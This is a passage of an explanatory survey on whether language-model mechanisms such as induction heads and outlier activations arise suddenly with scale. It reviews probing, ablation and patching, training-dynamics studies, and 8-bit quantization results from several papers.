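# Do new internal mechanisms appear suddenly as language models scale?

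## What it would mean for a mechanism to arrive only with scale

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Developers have built increasingly large models, which can do things that smaller ones cannot. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside these networks, researchers have also reported several internal mechanisms that they found in a large model but not in the smaller ones they checked. These include the induction head (a component that continues repeated sequences), a few abnormally large internal values, and the choice of a rhyming word before the model writes the line that ends in it. It is hard to establish that such a mechanism has no counterpart in smaller models, or that it arrives all at once.

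A mechanism is a computation inside a network that causes a particular behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which one a model uses. For example, one model might answer a multiplication question by recalling the answer from its training text, while another might work out the product. A new behaviour in a larger model could therefore come from a new mechanism or from an existing one that has become strong enough to produce it.

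### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this out as a sum. With normalisation steps left out, the vector at a given position after $L$ layers is

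$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_\ell$ is what the attention part of layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_\ell$ is what the rest of that layer adds. The model turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask how much any one component pushed the model towards a given word.

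The attention part of a layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies from them in proportion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which the model has to connect "plays" with "Jordan". The rest of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and seems to do much of the factual recall. A head can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a computation in which one head depends on another head's result needs at least two layers, no matter how large each layer is.

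A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so units are poor candidates for the basic elements of the model's internal representation. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents one concept, such as a word or a rhyme sound. If a concept has its own direction $\phi$, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector $h$. Many concepts seem to have their own direction, but there are known exceptions. A circuit is the set of connected parts that carries out a mechanism.

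### What each method can establish

Four methods do most of the work in the cases that follow, and they license different conclusions.

In probing, a researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input with some property, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy on fresh inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A complicated probe may learn to work out the label itself, so careful researchers also train the probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. A probe that fails proves little, because the model may hold the information in a form that this probe cannot read.

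Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. If the behaviour then fails, the component was necessary for it in that model. If the behaviour persists, the component may still matter, since networks often have more than one way to produce the same output.

Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect. The researcher takes an activation from the run on one input, puts it in the same place in the run on the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output shifts towards the first input's answer, the model uses the information in that activation. Researchers can also replace all the activations outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit produces the behaviour alone. It usually does so only in part. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

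Steering adds a vector to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction for some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output moves towards the concept, the direction has a causal influence. But the added vector may work through a pathway that the model never uses without steering. If a small model responds to a steering vector for a rhyme word, we know that it can react to such a signal, but not that it produces one itself.

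*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows in a small experiment that a model can contain information without using it. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens, to count black shapes on a grid. It reached 100% accuracy on counts from one to ten. In the final layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet when they replaced the model's representation of such a patch in an image with one shape with the representation from an image with two, the model still answered "one". In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same replacement changed the answer to "two". A researcher using only a probe would have placed the mechanism in the wrong layers. This is one tiny model on an artificial task, though the pattern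 held across the 20 image pairs they tested this way.

Something similar happens in language models. In one setting that *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) covers, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing. This complicates comparisons between model sizes. For example, if a probe finds information about a coming word in a small model, that doesn't show that the model has a rudimentary form of planning.

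### What can grow

The "scale" of a language model includes its parameters, its layers and its training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of layers determines how many steps a computation can have in sequence, and the number of training tokens measures how much text the model was trained on. Developers usually increase several of these together, so a larger model in a family is deeper and wider than a smaller one and may also have been trained on more text. A mechanism that appears "at 7 billion parameters" might therefore result from the extra layers.

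A change in architecture or training data can produce a new mechanism without any increase in model size. Barez and colleagues describe a small modification to attention that lets one-layer models form the induction mechanism, which they otherwise never develop. They also describe experiments on synthetic data in which transformers learned to pick up patterns from the prompt only if items in the training data came in bursts and included a long tail of rare ones. When the same content was spread out evenly, the models memorised it instead. If a company's new model is larger than its predecessor but also has a new data mixture and new post-training, nobody outside the company can attribute a new mechanism to size alone.

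A change can be sudden along one of these axes and gradual along another. If a mechanism forms within 1% of the training run in every model of a family, and is slightly stronger in each larger model, it arrives abruptly in training tokens but smoothly in parameters. The reverse is also possible. A mechanism that needs two attention heads in sequence cannot form in an ordinary one-layer model but can form in a two-layer model, even if it takes most of training to do so. Calendar time is another axis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, suggests that if AI systems take over AI research, capabilities could rise sharply in a short time and still be on trend relative to the computation and research effort that went into them.

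Even along a single axis, such as training time, behaviour can also change suddenly while the mechanism behind it forms gradually. In the phenomenon called grokking, a small network trained on modular arithmetic memorises its training examples early and fails on new ones for a long time, after which its accuracy on new ones rises sharply. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis which found that the circuit that does the arithmetic properly grows steadily through the long plateau, and that accuracy jumps once this circuit outweighs the memorised answers and training clears them away. Judged by the test score alone, this is a phase change, meaning a large change within a narrow range of training or size, but the circuit took far longer to form.

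### Three questions for each case

- Is the mechanism absent from smaller models, or only weak in them?
- Does it arrive within a narrow range, and a range of what?
- Does it then recur in the same form in other models?

A precursor is a weaker or partial form of a mechanism in a smaller or earlier model. Researchers who want to show that a mechanism has no precursor must prove a negative with imperfect tools. Some tools compare two models and list the features that only one of them seems to have. Barez and colleagues warn that these lists contain false positives, partly because the other model may represent the same concept along a different direction. They advise treating every "exclusive" feature as a hypothesis. The best evidence of absence would be a causal test, such as patching, that works clearly in the large model and fails at every layer and position in the small one. A smaller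 but reliable effect in the small model would point to a precursor.

Whether a mechanism seems to appear suddenly depends on how closely spaced the models are. If a family has one member with 1 billion parameters and another with 10 billion, a mechanism that strengthens evenly between those sizes will look like a jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same point about capabilities, noting that five data points spread over many orders of magnitude can make a smooth trend look broken. Scoring thresholds and random seeds can create the same illusion. A claim of suddenness therefore means little unless it specifies the axis, such as parameter count, and the interval along it.

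Interpretability researchers use the term "universality" when the same mechanism recurs in models that different people trained separately. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models share an algorithm but encode it differently, from a strong one, in which the internal representations also match. They find more support for the weak version. Sawant and Krejčí regard some form of universality as a precondition for interpretability research, because otherwise researchers would have to decipher every network from scratch. Universality also bears on the role of scale. If a mechanism appears in one large model but not in another of the same size, then size may be necessary for it but is not sufficient.

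### Why continuity matters for safety

Developers can test a safety method only on models that exist. To rely on it for the next model, they have to assume that the next model will be similar in the relevant ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls its version of this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data. Under this assumption, a developer can test its methods step by step and correct flaws as it finds them, without having to prepare for arbitrarily capable systems at every stage. Some surprises are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. If a model went from being unable to do a dangerous task to doing it reliably in a single step, that surprise would be too large.

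The evidence for the assumption is reasonably good, but it covers only models up to about 2024. Researchers could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. Scores on individual tasks were less predictable, but a search of the literature found only a few jumps from chance level to above 90%. Two that the paper names, GPT-3's on maths word problems and GPT-4's on a deliberately tricky reasoning task, each came with roughly ten times more training computation.

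All of this concerns capabilities, but a capability can improve smoothly while the mechanism behind it changes. Such a change matters little for a safety method that only checks outputs, but a great deal for one that reads or edits activations. For example, a monitor that uses a particular direction in the residual stream to detect deception relies on the next model representing deception in a similar way. Precursors would make such methods testable ahead of time. If a 1-billion-parameter model already has a weak form of a mechanism, researchers can study it with little compute and build the monitor before the strong form exists. Without a smaller counterpart, they can't study the mechanism until it is already operating in the larger model.

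Other evidence, by contrast, suggests that models become more similar with scale. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that as networks grow they represent the same items in increasingly similar ways, even when one learned from images and another from text. They conjectured that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the trend was an artefact. Many similarity scores stay above zero even for unrelated representations. With $n$ items and vectors of width $d$, this baseline grows roughly as $d/n$, so wider models look more alike by default, and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper models. When they estimated the chance level by shuffling the items and corrected for it, the trend in overall geometry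 largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends to the network of shortest links that joins all the items, but weakens when the distances must match too. Larger models therefore do seem to agree more about which items are related.

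Two models can have similar internal representations and still compute different things. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on inputs it had never seen, but in its last hidden layer the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. A standard similarity analysis rated this network as very close to one that had learned only the easy property, and very different from one that had learned only the hard property. A large language model that keeps its old mechanisms and adds a new one could look just as close to a smaller model that lacks the new one. The same bias makes precursors easy to miss, since a weak mechanism in a small model may account for very little of the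 variance in its activations.

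## Induction heads and the sudden change early in training

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the score for "Dursley" as the next token. Researchers know more about how this mechanism forms than about any other that seems to appear suddenly, because it also forms in models small enough to analyze in detail.

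### How the circuit completes "Mrs" with "Dursley"

The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. An example input is "Mrs Dursley had a sister. Mrs", where we assume each word is one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley" it attends to "Mrs" and writes a copy into the residual stream. The vector at that position now holds two facts: the token here is "Dursley", and the one before it was "Mrs".
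2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the final "Mrs". It compares this token with the previous-token information at every earlier position. The match is at "Dursley", so most of its attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the final position, which raises the score for "Dursley" as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token appears again, the head must attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's score. The model can't have learned the order of random tokens from its training text, so a head that passes this test is using the context.

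A single standard attention layer can't do this. Each head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position and a key vector $k_j$ at each earlier position, and its attention weight on position $j$ grows with $q_i^\top k_j$. In the first layer, each key depends only on the token at its own position and on the position itself. The key at "Dursley" is therefore the same whether "Mrs" or "Mr" came before it, so the head can't give "Dursley" more weight for having followed "Mrs". Adding a second head to the same layer doesn't help, because neither head can use the other's output.

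There is at least one other way to build the circuit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version in which the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that one. This version also needs two layers.

### What changes early in training

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied 34 transformers and saved snapshots of each during training. The small models had one to six layers, and some were "attention-only", meaning they had no MLPs. The larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

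They wanted to know how much each model used its context, so they compared its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should have a lower loss at token 500, and the paper calls the size of this difference in-context learning. (Other researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is narrower.)

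This number barely changes for most of training, but between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A value of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. Induction heads form in the same window, and the overall training loss has a visible bump there, the only place where the curve isn't convex. Such a bump is unusual because most new abilities affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss. One-layer models have no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

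Changes in individual predictions are consistent with this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better during the window at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

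More surprisingly, the final score hardly depends on model size. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both end up near 0.4 nats. The large model still predicts better at every position, but most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and from then on both models improve by about the same amount. Using positions other than 50 and 500 changed the result little. On this measure, the larger models did not acquire more of the ability.

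It is less clear how sharp the change is in the larger models. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one about every 50 million tokens, and saw the change between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. They saved the larger models only at each doubling of the number of training steps, so most of those have one snapshot at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. These snapshots show that the change happens within a doubling or two, but not how steep it is. Each model was also trained only once, and nearly all the models in a series saw the same text in the same order. A set of small models trained only on books went through the same change, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of the data caused it.

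### Giving a one-layer model the missing piece

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In an ordinary model, the key at "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs". In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

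$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a number learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mrs". The query from the second "Mrs" then matches at "Dursley" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. The head still copies from "Dursley" itself, since the change affects only the keys.

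With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The modification adds one number per head, or twelve for a one-layer model of this kind, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain why the ordinary one-layer model lacked the mechanism.

The other main test was ablation, in which the researchers removed attention heads one at a time across the snapshots and measured in-context learning after each of more than 50,000 removals. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. For most other heads, removal appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

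"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not include ablations of the larger models, because the compute required grows faster than the model does. The paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models. In small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence that they account for some in-context learning as strong, and the evidence that they account for most of it as medium. In large models, the evidence is only medium and largely correlational. The rival explanation that most worried the researchers is that larger models have room for many other pairs of cooperating heads. If all such pairs form in the same period of training, induction heads might be only a small part of what changes.

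The small-model result is solid. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by the similarity of the curves.

### Why one layer is not enough

The ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, but a failure in training doesn't prove that no one-layer model could do the task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a minimum size for such a model. Let $n$ be the length of the text, $h$ the number of heads, $m$ the width of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits in each number. A one-layer transformer can do the task only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. In a two-layer transformer, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed while $p$ grows with $\log n$. The one-layer model must be exponentially larger in the sense that doubling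 the text doubles its minimum size but adds only a constant to what two layers need.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending a message. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and needs the bit at that place in Alice's list. Alice doesn't know $i^*$ and can send only one message. It must contain at least $k$ bits, since with fewer bits two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob couldn't tell them apart. Now they write a text together:

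$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Bob sets the $e$ just before the bit he needs to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. The text ends in "?", so a model that can do induction outputs the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob needs. In the earlier example, "?" corresponds to "Mrs" and the bit corresponds to "Dursley".

In a one-layer model, what a head writes at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Each token's weight depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". The average therefore splits into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute:

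$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

$A$ is the weighted sum over Alice's tokens and $Z_A$ is the sum of their weights, while $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over the remaining tokens. Alice can send $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$ for each head instead of her list. This takes about $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ bits in total. Bob then adds his part and finishes the computation to get the answer. Since no message much shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, and so to $n$. The argument fails with two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at $f_i$ can already contain $e_i$, which only Bob knows, so Alice can't compute her part alone.

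The theorem constrains real models less than "exponentially larger" might suggest. The small models at Anthropic had 12 heads per layer, each 64 numbers wide. At 16 bits per number, the product is about 12,000, which is more than their context of 8,192 tokens. So the theorem alone doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model of that size. It shows that any one-layer solution would be wasteful and would have to grow with the text. The evidence that training doesn't find such a solution comes from experiments. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can represent even a harder version of the task, in which the model must match the last several tokens and not just one.

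### How gradual learning can produce a sudden drop

A second layer makes the circuit possible but doesn't explain why it forms so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) traced the abruptness to parts of the circuit that are of little use without each other.

Their toy model has three quantities, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and only the product matters. They used vectors, but single numbers show the idea. If the product should equal 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and training changes $a$ at the rate

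$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. When all three reach 0.5, the rate is about 0.22, more than twenty times as fast. Growth in each quantity speeds up the others, so the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls quickly. If $b$ and $c$ start at their final value of 1, the rate is $1-a$, so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

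To see whether an induction circuit behaves like this, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small artificial task. The model saw two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label. It then saw one of the images again and had to give its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the context but not which one. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

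The researchers then repeated the training while holding chosen parts of the computation at their finished values from the start, a method they call clamping. In a version with a single second-layer head, the sudden change took about 200,000 training steps. When they supplied the whole first-layer computation, it took about 75,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, and the model had to learn only to copy it to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning, with no plateau. They concluded that three sub-circuits interact: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the current token against those copies, and copying the answer to the output.

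Each of the three parts is learned smoothly only if the others are already in place. In a normal run, the parts slow each other's learning at first and later speed it up, so one wouldn't see them growing steadily.

The sub-circuits also explain some of the timing. More kinds of image delayed only the matching sub-circuit, while more possible labels delayed only the copying one, and either was enough to delay the whole circuit. The experiments also show that ablation can miss a head's contribution. The strongest induction head could solve the task almost alone, with 98% accuracy, yet removing it also left accuracy at about 98% because the weaker heads made up for it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect.

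A mathematical analysis found a similar set of parts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that, under idealised assumptions, training can move its weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. Only three mattered in their experiments: one for attending to the previous item, one for matching and one for output. They also proved that these three emerge in a fixed order, and that the time until the circuit appears grows with the square of the context length.

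*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign that a run of especially useful text just before the jump caused it. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads appeared abruptly. Inserting influential examples from an earlier or later stage into the critical window worked as well, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of the examples in the window masked. This is consistent with the model accumulating progress from ordinary text until the parts of the mechanism begin to reinforce each other.

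All of this work on the cause of the jump uses small models, artificial tasks, or both. But the explanation depends only on the circuit having parts whose effects multiply together, which is true of the induction circuit in models of any size.

### Tasks that produce several jumps

An induction head can only copy an answer that is already in the text. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer a problem that copying alone can't solve. The model saw four labeled items and then a new item to label. Each text used one of three "tasks", which assigned labels to the items differently. The model had to infer the task from the examples and then recall the new item's label under that task.

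Accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own circuit:

- At 30–40%, the model ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorised for the new item. With three tasks, this is right about a third of the time.
- At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each belonged to.
- At 100%, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used these pairs to infer the task.

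The middle step looks odd, since labels without their items seem useless. But they can rule answers out. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items share a label, and the new item has label X under one task and Y under the other. If X appears among the examples, it belongs to some other item, so the answer must be Y. With four examples and $K$ possible items, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model guesses otherwise. The expected accuracy is

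$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

which is about 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. The trained models matched the prediction closely. As $K$ grows, the middle circuit improves accuracy less and less, and its step becomes hard to see. With 128 or more items, models seemed to skip it. With a single task, accuracy rose in one step, as in the simpler copying experiments.

The number of visible jumps therefore depends on the data as well as on the mechanisms. It also depends on the architecture. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly, because one head specialised in recalling memorised labels while the other learned to use the examples. Yet they still measured an abrupt change in one head's attention patterns, which barely showed in the accuracy curve. This is the reverse of grokking, where a gradually growing circuit produces a sudden jump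 in accuracy. Large models have many heads, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing inside them changed suddenly.

### Training tokens, layers and parameters

If induction heads needed a certain number of parameters, their timing should depend on model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this directly. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters, the smallest with only two layers, and added public models of up to 7 billion. Model size made no significant difference. What mattered was the batch size $B$, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, the length of each sequence. The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form was close to

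$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

and the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens with 16 sequences per update and about 400 million with 512. The same model can thus form induction heads almost nine times later, counted in tokens, because of a setting that has nothing to do with its size.

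The formula probably doesn't apply exactly to other training set-ups. For Anthropic's small models, which processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, it gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the change happened between 1 and 3 billion. Those sequences are longer than the ones used to derive the formula, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also measure only when the rise starts, while the range of 1 to 3 billion covers the whole change.

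Their results on context length seem to conflict with the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, but both can be right. In ordinary text, the heads formed earlier with longer sequences, measured in updates rather than tokens, whereas in the idealised task longer sequences delay them. A longer sequence makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also contains more repeated pairs to learn from. The heads need this repetition to form. No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, and on artificial text they failed to form when repeated pairs were too rare or the second token was too unpredictable.

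More recent models also form induction heads early, though it is hard to say exactly when. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token and found the heads within roughly the first 2% of training in all three. For one of them, the earliest public snapshot comes after 20 billion tokens, and it already contains induction heads. For another, OLMo 1B, Xu dates the circuit to about 23 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues had expected the transition before 4 billion. Xu counts a head only if its attention to the right token is at least 50 times a baseline, and a strict threshold gives a later date. (The particular heads that do the job also change during training, which is a question about persistence.)

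Sudden changes may not require models of this size. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Partway through training, its output shifted from fragments to whole words. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled ones peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is much weaker evidence than the work on induction heads, because Hong and Hong measured only the model's output. A gradual improvement in predicting each character could produce a fairly sharp rise in complete words without any new circuit.

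Induction heads form within a narrow stretch of training, and they need at least two layers unless someone changes the architecture. Parameter count has no comparable threshold, at least above the smallest models tested.

Whether induction heads have a precursor depends on what counts as one. One-layer models have heads that copy earlier tokens, so they have the copying half of the mechanism without the matching half. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, two-layer transformers learning artificial sequences first predicted whichever tokens were common in the context, then rapidly switched to predicting what had followed the current token. But the cruder solution seemed to delay the better one, so it was at least partly a competitor, and a researcher who saw it could not have inferred that induction heads were about to form.

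Researchers could have learned a great deal about induction heads from a two-layer model. It contains the whole circuit and goes through the same change early in training as a model with 13 billion parameters. If they had studied only one-layer models, however wide, they would have missed the mechanism.

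## Outlier activations that spread at about 6.7 billion parameters

Induction heads form early in training, at a point that depends little on parameter count. But researchers have reported a jump in outlier activations that does depend on model size, at about 6.7 billion parameters.

An outlier activation is a value in the residual stream that is far larger than the values around it. The vector at each token position has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In many models, a few of these dimensions contain values several times as large as the rest, and they tend to be the same dimensions whatever the text is about. Engineers care about outliers because they interfere with quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

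### How one large value ruins 8-bit arithmetic

A common 8-bit format stores whole numbers from −127 to 127. To convert a list of activations, one finds the largest absolute value $M$, multiplies every entry by $127/M$ and rounds. Dividing by the same factor later recovers each entry to the nearest multiple of $M/127$, so a single large entry makes the rounding coarser for the whole list.

Dettmers (2022), in the blog post *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives an example with nine ordinary activations, the largest of which is −2.11. The spacing is then about 0.017. Adding a tenth entry of −67 increases it to about 0.53, which changes the other values considerably:

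| Original value | After 8-bit storage, no outlier | After 8-bit storage, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |

Most of the information in the small values is gone, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In a model with 13 billion parameters, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model at full precision. When they kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and scaled each remaining row and column separately, perplexity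 returned to 12.45.

### The jump in ten models

Dettmers and colleagues looked for outliers in four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. They called a dimension an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Other dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. They chose 6 because handling everything above it separately was enough to prevent the damage from quantization, and they set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have just one outlier feature.

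Here are their results, ordered by perplexity on web text:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
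| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rises from 62% to 100%, and the share of positions with them rises from 28% to 75%. The typical outlier more than doubles in magnitude, from 17 to 40. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions.

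However, the two models on either side of this jump come from different developers, who used different software. Within the Fairseq family, the nearest smaller model has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. The 2.7 billion model also has fewer affected layers and positions than the one with 1.3 billion. The data are therefore too sparse and uneven to locate a threshold at 6.7 billion.

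### Perplexity instead of parameter count

When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same results against perplexity, they saw a smooth curve that steepened as perplexity fell. They concluded that the outliers did not emerge suddenly, and that researchers might be able to predict their emergence by studying smaller models.

The number of outlier features supports this best. It never falls as perplexity improves, but in one case it falls as size increases. The Fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters has four outlier features and predicts the text much better than the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion, which has two. Perplexity also reflects the quality and amount of training data, so outliers seem to depend on how much a model has learned and not just on its size. *S2D* (2026) found something similar in vision models, where outliers grew with both the scale and the duration of pretraining.

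The share of layers affected changes less smoothly. Even with the models ordered by perplexity, it falls from 64% to 52%, and later rises from 62% to 100% while perplexity improves only from 13.8 to 13.3. The smooth curve is drawn through ten uneven points. So the perplexity plot undermines the claim that 6.7 billion parameters is special, but it doesn't show that the spread through the last third of the layers was gradual.

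The quantization results are better evidence about small models. Dettmers and colleagues tested 8-bit arithmetic with separate scaling for each row and column, both with and without the special treatment of outliers. In the 125-million-parameter model, that treatment reduced perplexity from 35.84 to 25.83, close to the full-precision value of 25.65. Outliers therefore already caused nearly all the damage in a model about one-fiftieth the size of the supposed threshold. The treatment helped much less at 1.3 billion parameters, reducing perplexity from 16.82 to 15.93. At 13 billion it helped more than at 1.3 billion, reducing perplexity from 16.48 to 12.45.

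### Large models without outliers

A model can exceed the threshold size without developing outlier features. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained models of 410 million to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Cohere and found no outlier features by Dettmers's definition. Their largest model averaged 77.31 on eight tasks before 8-bit conversion and 77.39 after it. OPT-66B, a Meta model of comparable size, lost about 42% of its performance on three of those tasks after conversion.

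To see which training choices matter, they trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with different settings:

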